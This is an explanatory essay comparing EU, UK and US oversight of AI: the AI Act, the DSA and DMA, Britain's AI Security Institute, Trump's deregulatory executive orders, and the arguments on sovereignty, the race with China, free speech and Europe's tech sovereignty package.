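# Transatlantic divergence in AI regulation and the dispute over foreign influence on American AI policy

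## How American, European and British oversight of AI came to differ

The European Union has a general law on artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Act of 2024, which binds any company that puts AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The United Kingdom has no such law and relies on its existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The United States has no general federal law on AI either, and since January 2025 its federal government has tried to keep regulation light, partly by opposing laws that individual states have passed.

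Since 2025 these differences have turned into a dispute about sovereignty, protectionism and foreign interference. The dispute is lopsided because most of the companies concerned are American. In *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (2025), Chhangani and Kumar of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, write that the US produced about forty large foundation models (models on which other products are built) in a year, compared with fifteen in China and three in the EU. A European rule for the largest models therefore applies mostly to American firms, whether or not that was the intention.

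### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. For the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, EU lawmakers set a start date of 2 December 2026.
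- **High risk.** This level covers uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers will have to assess risks, keep logs, document the system and arrange for human oversight, though in 2026 EU lawmakers put these duties back to December 2027 at the earliest.
- **Transparency risk.** Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. These rules have applied since August 2026.
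- **Minimal or no risk.** Spam filters and AI in video games, for instance, face no requirements under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall here.

The four levels apply to uses of AI, but one large model can have many uses, from writing poems to screening job applicants. The Act therefore sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. The Commission's working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) and can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell the firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright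 law, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the first two duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the duties in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act apply. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the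 risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. An American laboratory that offers its model to Europeans through an app is therefore covered, and it generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for trials in real-world conditions. It also does not govern a model that a company sells only to Americans and whose output stays in America.

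The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other systems. In early 2026 the Office could only engage informally with the companies. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists them in order of severity. The Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to source code. Finally, it can require the provider to fix a problem or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion.

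A small organisation holds these large powers. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff across six units, several of which promote AI rather than regulate it. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and says there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the best-known company that declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet all its duties under the Act and convince the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate. It can also expect more requests for information.

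### Two laws that are not the AI Act

Much of what American officials attack as European technology regulation comes from two other laws. One, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers online platforms and their content. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), social networks, marketplaces and app stores must give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, let users report illegal content, and label advertising. The strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission enforces those duties itself and can fine a company up to 6% of its global turnover.

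The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", platforms so large that smaller businesses can hardly avoid them. It forbids gatekeepers, for example, from ranking their own products above those of rivals. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act*, the Commission has named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Most are based in the United States.

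Neither law is specifically about AI, and confusing them with the AI Act distorts the history of the dispute. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA, partly over the "deceptive design" of its paid blue checkmark. The US Trade Representative then threatened fees or restrictions on European services, TechInformed reported. Later that month the US government imposed visa bans on five Europeans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner whom Bloomberg Government's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) describes as an architect of the DSA. The AI Act can hardly have triggered the threat or the bans, because the Commission would not have the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for another eight months.

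The AI Act and the DSA overlap in places. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot built into X, spread on the platform, the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's ban on systems that produce such images was still most of a year away. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also enforced the AI Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems inside the largest platforms, those designated under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A product like Grok can therefore fall under both laws. Complaints about how Europe treats speech on social media are still mostly about the DSA.

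### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

The UK left the EU before the AI Act existed, and its governments have so far avoided passing a general AI law. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, to apply five principles in their fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a route to redress. Ministers argued that these regulators knew the risks in their sectors and that legislating too early would hold back innovation. Labour took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

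*The New Rules of AI* (2025), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the British approach "compliance-lite" relative to the EU's and points to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which emphasises data centres, technology hubs and growth. The label is fair for AI-specific duties, but companies that use AI must still follow British law on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights.

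Britain did create a new body to test AI models, AISI, which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside its science and technology department. Its researchers examine models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and try to break the safeguards that developers put around them. Some of this testing happens before a model's public release. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not address questions of free speech.

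AISI is not a regulator. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a launch, and a company that stopped cooperating would not break any law. This gives developers less reason to treat its staff as adversaries, and the institute can give ministers technical knowledge that few governments have. It is hard to say how much this would help if a developer and the institute seriously disagreed about a release.

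### Washington's change of course

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which described both the promise of AI and risks such as fraud, discrimination and threats to national security. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, Biden required developers to report to the government on the training and safety testing of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Congress had not put these requirements into law, so the next president could cancel them by revoking the order. Donald Trump did so on the day of his inauguration, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By contrast, the EU can change the AI Act only through its legislative procedure, apart from some details that the Commission can adjust.

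Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order required officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order, suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan.

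The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Chhangani and Kumar describe its three pillars. The first was to cut regulation, promote open-source models and speed up the use of AI in industry. The second was to build the power supply, chip factories and data centres that AI needs. The third was to export the full range of American AI technology to allies and to counter China's influence in international bodies. Federal testing continued under the plan, which assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. The Commerce Department had formed CAISI in June 2025 from the US AI Safety Institute, which was created under Biden.

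In the speech that launched the plan, Trump asked for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes these words with approval. Overriding state law with federal law on the same subject is called preemption. The Senate had just rejected it, voting 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to limit the states through the annual defence bill also failed.

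Trump then acted alone, signing the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. He argued that fifty different state regimes burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states force "ideological bias" into models, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. He also argued that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders.

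The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Within 90 days the Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for grounds on which existing federal powers might already override state rules. Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress, but barred them from proposing to override state measures on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

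That draft became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to create no new federal body to regulate AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, but could no longer regulate AI development, "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI, or penalise developers for what third parties do with their models.

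The framework is not binding. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describe it as a list of recommendations and interpret it as an opening move in a negotiation with Congress. They note that it contains little about the risks of the most advanced models, beyond asking that security agencies understand them. To them, its limits on the states and its light federal regulation suggest that the administration would prefer to leave some of these matters unregulated at both levels. Republicans were not united behind the framework. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI developers and override state laws only where they conflicted with its own protections.

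"Deregulatory" thus fairly describes the federal government's general policy, but not the country as a whole. The consultancy Control Risks (2026) points out that only Congress or the courts can overturn a state law, so an executive order cannot. California, Colorado and Texas had all passed significant AI laws by the end of 2025. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency among the subjects states had covered.

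Interest in regulation also does not follow party lines neatly. In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic think tank, took a Republican state legislator from Utah and two Democrats, from Virginia and Massachusetts, to Paris and Brussels. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes the Americans as excited about new AI rules on both continents, while many of the EU officials they met wanted to simplify theirs. These were not the roles usually expected of each side, though three legislators who chose to join such a tour are not a representative sample.

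Even the federal government is hands-off only in some respects. Control Risks notes that, during a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's Claude models, the government signalled that it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which Biden had also relied on. Later in 2026, Trump signed an order to widen voluntary security oversight of the most advanced models without requiring them to be licensed.

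### From Bletchley to Paris

For a while the three governments had seemed to be moving together. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that governments should study the risks together. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. A group of governments also agreed to link their testing institutes, which led to the founding of an international network that November.

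The third meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a different name, the AI Action Summit, and a wider agenda that included investment, jobs and the environment. About sixty countries, including France, India and China, signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the US and the UK did not.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for different reasons, not as a bloc. Vice President JD Vance, who wanted less government than the declaration implied, warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national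 security.

### What the dispute turns on

The AI Act rests on the view that the right to set rules for a company belongs to the government of the market where it sells, rather than the government of the country where it is based. Americans are also divided on this question. Trump complains that US states regulate beyond their borders, much as American officials complain about Brussels.

Legislators, researchers and campaigners have long crossed the Atlantic to exchange views on policy, as GMF's three guests did. In its account of their tour, the think tank lists travel restrictions on researchers and policymakers among the strains in transatlantic relations.

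Systems of AI oversight differ in who may test a model. In Britain, an institute can test a model if the developer invites it to. In the EU, a regulator has been able to insist on testing since August 2026. A third option is to let only the company that made the model test it.

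## The American case against European rules

American officials have made their case against European oversight of AI mostly in speeches. Vice President JD Vance made most of that case at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, in the earliest of these speeches under Trump's second presidency. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance said, as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He was there to talk about AI opportunity, and he hoped for a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions, according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). Madhani and Adamson's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that Vance promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and that the US would never restrict its citizens' free speech. Vance also said it troubled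 the administration that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Supporters saw the speech as a break with Europe's whole approach. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of risk-averse, "speech-limiting" regulation and a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need a regulator's permission to try something new.

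### "Global governance"

Over the next eighteen months the White House directed its strongest language at the United Nations, usually through Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", words that Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes with dismay. The next day the UN launched a yearly forum on AI, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a platform for governments to discuss safety and the needs of developing countries.

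Kratsios repeated the point at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US instead offered "real AI sovereignty", by which Kratsios meant that countries should build their own systems on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). One reason for the policy, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), is that Russia and China influence what transnational organisations write. A State Department official did, however, see value in coordinating on concrete harms.

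President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence" (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He also complained about the UN in general, referring to "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected" (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant paraphrased him as saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models (*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). That is narrower than his General Assembly remark, which was about control of the technology as a whole.

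The day after Trump's speech, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The administration does make some agreements, though. During the same period, the US and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

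These statements don't quite apply to the AI Act, though they are often cited against it. The EU makes law for its own market and isn't a world body in which Russia or China has a vote. The case against the Act needs more specific arguments, and there are at least four.

### Rules without a vote

When the AI Office orders an American company to evaluate a model, American voters cannot remove the officials who gave the order or the legislators who allowed it. This would matter less if European firms carried most of the burden, because European politicians would then hear from their own employers and workers when a rule went wrong. But on this view, the strictest duties fall mostly on companies from outside Europe. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites a count of twelve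 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Seven are American and one is European.

The Act would intrude on American sovereignty only if it governed what Americans do among themselves, and on its face it does not. A laboratory that serves only Americans has no obligations under it. Governments routinely set terms for imports. German and Japanese carmakers build the cars they sell in the United States to American safety standards, though German and Japanese voters had no say in those standards. American export controls go further, because they can restrict chips made abroad by foreign companies if American technology was used to make them.

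I think this reply defeats the argument on legal grounds but answers it less completely on economic ones. A company trains a large model once, at great expense, and may prefer to sell the same version everywhere, so a change it makes to satisfy European regulators can also reach American users. The company chooses to do this, but it may have no affordable alternative. How much of the argument survives depends on how often companies are in that position.

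The administration also sometimes relies on a different principle, that a company answers first to the government of its home country. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, and that an official gave the reason "Because they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The principle is coherent, but it would leave every country that imports AI with little say over that AI.

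### The race with China

"WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in a mid-September 2026 post, adding that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. The post was a response to American company leaders who wanted to slow development and pass federal legislation (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*), and was not about Europe.

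Nagrath applies the same reasoning to the AI Act. American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, so Chinese developers bear almost none of the Act's burden. They can spend the money they save on better models, or on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Nagrath also objects that the Act sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover. Microsoft's turnover in fiscal 2025 was $281.7 billion, while its projected annual revenue from AI was $13 billion. Nagrath uses the Act's highest ceiling, 7%, which applies to banned practices. At the 3% ceiling for general-purpose models, Microsoft's maximum fine would still be about $8.5 billion.

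The argument holds only if compliance takes a significant amount of money, staff or time compared with what the laboratories spend on development, and estimates of how much it takes are disputed. It also depends on Chinese developers being free of comparable burdens at home, although since 2023 China has required security assessments and registration for public chatbots that could influence opinion.

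The best reply to the argument that the Act weakens American companies against Chinese rivals is that its costs come from doing business in Europe. Chinese firms avoid those costs because they have hardly any European customers, and they would face the same duties if they won some. An American company could also avoid the costs by leaving Europe. If it stays, it presumably expects to earn more there than the rules cost it, in which case Europe still adds to the money it has for competing with China. The large fines complicate this a little, since fear of one could delay a launch even by a company that means to comply.

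On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the US was leading China "by a lot", but Nagrath warned in an article published the same day that the performance gap was narrowing. The cost of complying with European rules is unlikely to decide the race if Trump is right, and although it matters more if the gap is closing, it would still be odd to blame mainly Brussels. Ten days before Trump's speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for the whole industry to develop its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the call, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

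### From rules on output to rules on speech

In Paris, Vice President Vance applied an older complaint about social media to AI, criticising the DSA by name for pressing platforms to take down content and police misinformation. The same worry extends to chatbots, which many people now ask about politics or medicine. A regulator that can order a company to reduce a model's risks to society might use that power to change the model's answers, and if the company sells one version worldwide, Americans would get the changed answers too. Congress could not pass such a rule itself, because the First Amendment forbids it to abridge the freedom of speech.

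This worry has some basis in the European texts. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes the broad category of harm to society as a whole. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess four specific risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups of people. An official who wanted to police opinion would probably rely on the manipulation category first.

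For that to happen, the AI Office would have to treat lawful opinions as a systemic risk, and companies would have to agree to make the change worldwide. The constitutional part of the argument also depends on American courts treating what a model writes as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

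The First Amendment also restrains only American government, so a European rule cannot violate it, whatever the rule's effects. The constitutional objection therefore applies to an American law copied from a European one. Critics of the Act itself have to argue that Europe could indirectly bring about what Congress may not do. The natural reply is that none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models specifies which opinions a model must express. Still, the AI Office has had its formal powers for only a few months, too short a time to show how it will interpret a phrase as broad as "society as a whole".

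If a model's output is speech, Vance's promise to "ensure" that American models are free from ideological bias is also a claim to government authority over speech, which creates a difficulty for his own position. The federal government can choose which models it buys, but it would find a general rule against bias much harder to defend in court.

### Going around Congress

The remaining argument is aimed more at American officials than at Europeans. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes the laws and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained in a 2024 letter that the Biden administration was working with Britain and the EU on AI without explicit direction from Congress. In April 2024 the administration had signed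 a memorandum with Britain to align how the two countries evaluate models. In September it signed an international AI treaty alongside the EU, which it had not sent to the Senate.

The fear behind this is reasonable. Officials from two governments can agree on how to test a model, companies can build their procedures around that method, and it can become the industry standard before Congress considers the subject or any legislator has voted for it.

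But neither agreement changed what American companies had to do. The memorandum placed no legal duty on any developer. A treaty that the president has signed but the Senate has not approved does not bind the United States. Biden's reporting requirement did bind developers, but it rested on an American statute rather than on either agreement. Trump could revoke it without Congress, as officials usually can when their predecessors acted without Congress.

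Cruz's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because legislators can't oversee an agreement they haven't seen. He wrote that the administration had not given Congress the memorandum.

The principle also applies to Republicans. In September 2025 the Trump administration signed its own technology memorandum with Britain, again without a vote in Congress. Three months later Trump issued the order against state AI laws, although the Senate had refused to suspend them.

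### No regulation, or American regulation

People who use these arguments want different things. The R Street Institute, and Vance in Paris, object mainly that European rules are heavy and come too early, an objection that would still apply if Washington adopted the same rules.

Trump is close to this camp but does not claim that AI companies should be beyond the government's reach. After Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president, Roytburg reports. In the same post Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and at the UN said that American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary. Trump thus prefers discretion to rules written in advance, which a company might reasonably find harder to plan around than the AI Act.

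Others want binding rules written by Americans. Senator Blackburn's draft bill, which includes a duty of care for developers, takes this approach, as do the AI laws of California and Colorado. Company leaders also asked for federal legislation in September 2026, and in his essay, Amodei called for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading laboratories. These executives are not hostile to international rules either. At the Security Council, Amodei asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing, according to ABC News. Nagrath takes a milder position than either camp, asking Europe to simplify its framework and work more closely with Washington.

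The argument about voters is a reason for Congress to decide how strictly to regulate AI, so it supports advocates of American rules much better than it supports opponents of regulation. An American who objects to the AI Act because nobody in the US voted for it could consistently want Congress to pass a similar law. Polls that Hashim and colleagues cite suggest that many voters would not choose less regulation. In these polls, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. Neither poll shows support for a law like Europe's.

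## The European case for regulating AI sold in Europe

European leaders answer American complaints by saying that a company that sells in the EU must follow EU law. "We set our own standards, we set our own regulations," Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 10 September 2025. According to Euronews (2025), Trump had just threatened extra tariffs in retaliation for a €2.95 billion antitrust fine on Google. Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) reports that two weeks earlier a Commission spokeswoman had called it the EU's "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory.

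Neither statement was specifically about the AI Act. Officials defend digital taxes, competition fines and the DSA in much the same words, so the argument needs checking against the AI Act itself. Some Americans accept the argument's starting point. The Atlantic Council's *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty* (2020) said that the EU "clearly has the right to regulate foreign companies" in its market, though it also asked whether the EU might stray into protectionism.

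### An ordinary power over a market

The AI Act sets conditions for selling in a market, as American safety standards do for imported cars. American rules on medicines are stricter than the Act in one respect, because they require a European drugmaker to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine in the United States. The developer of a general-purpose model does not need the AI Office's approval before putting it on sale.

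The comparison establishes that the EU has the authority to make such rules, but not that the rules are good. Drug regulators can rely on decades of clinical trials, while researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangers of an AI model. An American official could accept the EU's right to regulate and still think the EU has used it badly.

The Act also bases its duties on what a system is for, how much computation went into training a model, and what the model can do, without mentioning nationality. Mistral AI, a Paris company and Europe's best-known developer of large models, has to meet the same requirements as OpenAI for a comparable model. European companies have objected to the Act too, which suggests that it does not burden only their American competitors. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive and the heads of dozens of other European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment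 maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

Von der Leyen made a similar point about the EU's wider digital rules in April 2025. RTÉ's *EU says it will enforce digital rules irrespective of CEO and location* quotes her listing cases against the Chinese-owned TikTok alongside those against X, Apple and Meta. Identical rules can still weigh more heavily on one country's companies, as the AI Act's strictest duties do on American ones. Europeans reply that this follows from American success. Rules for the largest banks also fall mostly on the countries where those banks are based, and few people call that discrimination. The comparison holds only if size is a reasonable guide to risk.

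Europeans also point out that American law often applies far outside the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaching American sanctions by moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The payments had passed through the American financial system in dollars, which was enough for American law to apply. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can compel American companies to hand over data, wherever they store it. The AI Act is easier to justify than either of these when it applies to a product sold in Europe, but it is more like them when it covers a foreign company only because people in the EU use its system's output.

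The EU has since made a similar claim. Since 18 August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let police and courts in member states order data directly from service providers, including those based outside the EU. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, explains how these orders can conflict with American law, which generally forbids the providers it covers from giving the content of communications directly to foreign governments. A company could therefore break American law by obeying a European order. American practice makes it hard for Washington to object to the AI Act solely because of its reach, though it doesn't prove that the Act is right.

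### Rights as a limit on bargaining

When Trump ties tariffs to digital rules, European officials often answer that they will not bargain over fundamental rights. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, defended the DSA and DMA in September 2025 as "fully protecting our fundamental rights", according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends application of European digital legislation*.

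The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal rank as its treaties, and the European Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision that violates it. In 2015 and 2020 the Court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because it found that American surveillance law left Europeans with too little protection. The Court could therefore undo a deal in which a commissioner gave up a right in exchange for lower tariffs.

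The argument is strongest for the AI Act's bans, such as those on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces, and much weaker for the rest of the law. No charter sets the threshold of 10^25 operations for heavier duties or the two-week deadline for providers' reports, and EU lawmakers have already postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Europe can negotiate over administrative details like these while refusing to bargain over privacy or equal treatment.

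### Two meanings of "sovereignty"

So far in this section, sovereignty has meant the EU's right to decide which rules apply in its market, whoever the sellers are. European leaders also use the word to mean independence from foreign suppliers, most of them American. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2025* quotes a speech in which von der Leyen used both ideas, calling on Europeans to "take control over the technologies" that drive their economies and to decide what kind of society they want to live in.

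Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026). European concern about this dependence predates Trump's second term. *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), from the EU's security studies institute (EUISS), traces the term "digital sovereignty" in official documents to 2019–2020 and links it to reducing Europe's exposure to outside coercion.

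Regulating companies' conduct and making Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers require different kinds of law. OpenAI can comply with a rule about conduct by testing its model, reporting incidents and keeping its documents in order. But independence depends on who controls the supplier, which compliance does not change. A law that pursues independence therefore has to treat companies differently according to where their owners are, which is what critics usually mean by protectionism.

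The European Commission keeps safety rules and sovereignty apart in its legal texts. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal to reduce reliance on foreign cloud providers, says that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". Evidence that the cloud proposal favours European firms is therefore not evidence that the AI Act does. But when the same politicians defend both laws in the name of sovereignty, it is understandable for Americans to suspect that the safety rules also have a commercial purpose.

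### The Technological Sovereignty Package

The European Commission presented its plan for technological independence on 3 June 2026. The Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists four parts: the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software, and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy system. The sums are large, including €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres by 2036. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), most of these are fundraising targets rather than money already committed.

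CADA is the part that matters most to American companies. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission says that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also wants to sort cloud services for the public sector into four "assurance levels":

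- **Level 1.** Providers assess themselves. Public authorities would have to buy at least this level.
- **Level 2.** An independent auditor checks the provider, as at the levels above. According to William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, about a fifth of public-sector work would fall here, and an American provider might have to wall off much of its European business to qualify.
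- **Level 3.** A company or government outside the EU must not control the provider, unless the Commission has recognised the country concerned. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* adds that staff involved in the service must generally be EU citizens.
- **Level 4.** No exception exists for recognised countries, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) says that the provider must also keep effective control over every software component.

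Each member state would assess which of its public services need a level above the first. The Commission expects that most will not need level 3 or 4. The levels also apply only to the cloud service through which a customer reaches an AI system, not to the system or its underlying model, so a ministry could presumably still run an American model on a cloud that Europeans control. Google has already gained access through S3NS, its joint venture with the French company Thales. The Commission chose S3NS as one of four suppliers for EU institutions, according to Tolomia (2026), in *The E.U. is moving to push U.S. cloud giants out*.

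The official reason for looking at ownership is legal exposure. According to Tolomia, Virkkunen said that American companies would struggle to reach the top levels because of the CLOUD Act. A server in Frankfurt is still exposed if an American court can give orders to the company that runs it. Von der Leyen has also said that the aim is to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's digital infrastructure, a remark quoted critically by Heiber (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce. The exception at level 3 fits this reasoning. To earn recognition, a country must protect personal data adequately, have no power to make providers disrupt their services, and keep its own market open to European cloud companies, though the last condition has more to do with trade than with security.

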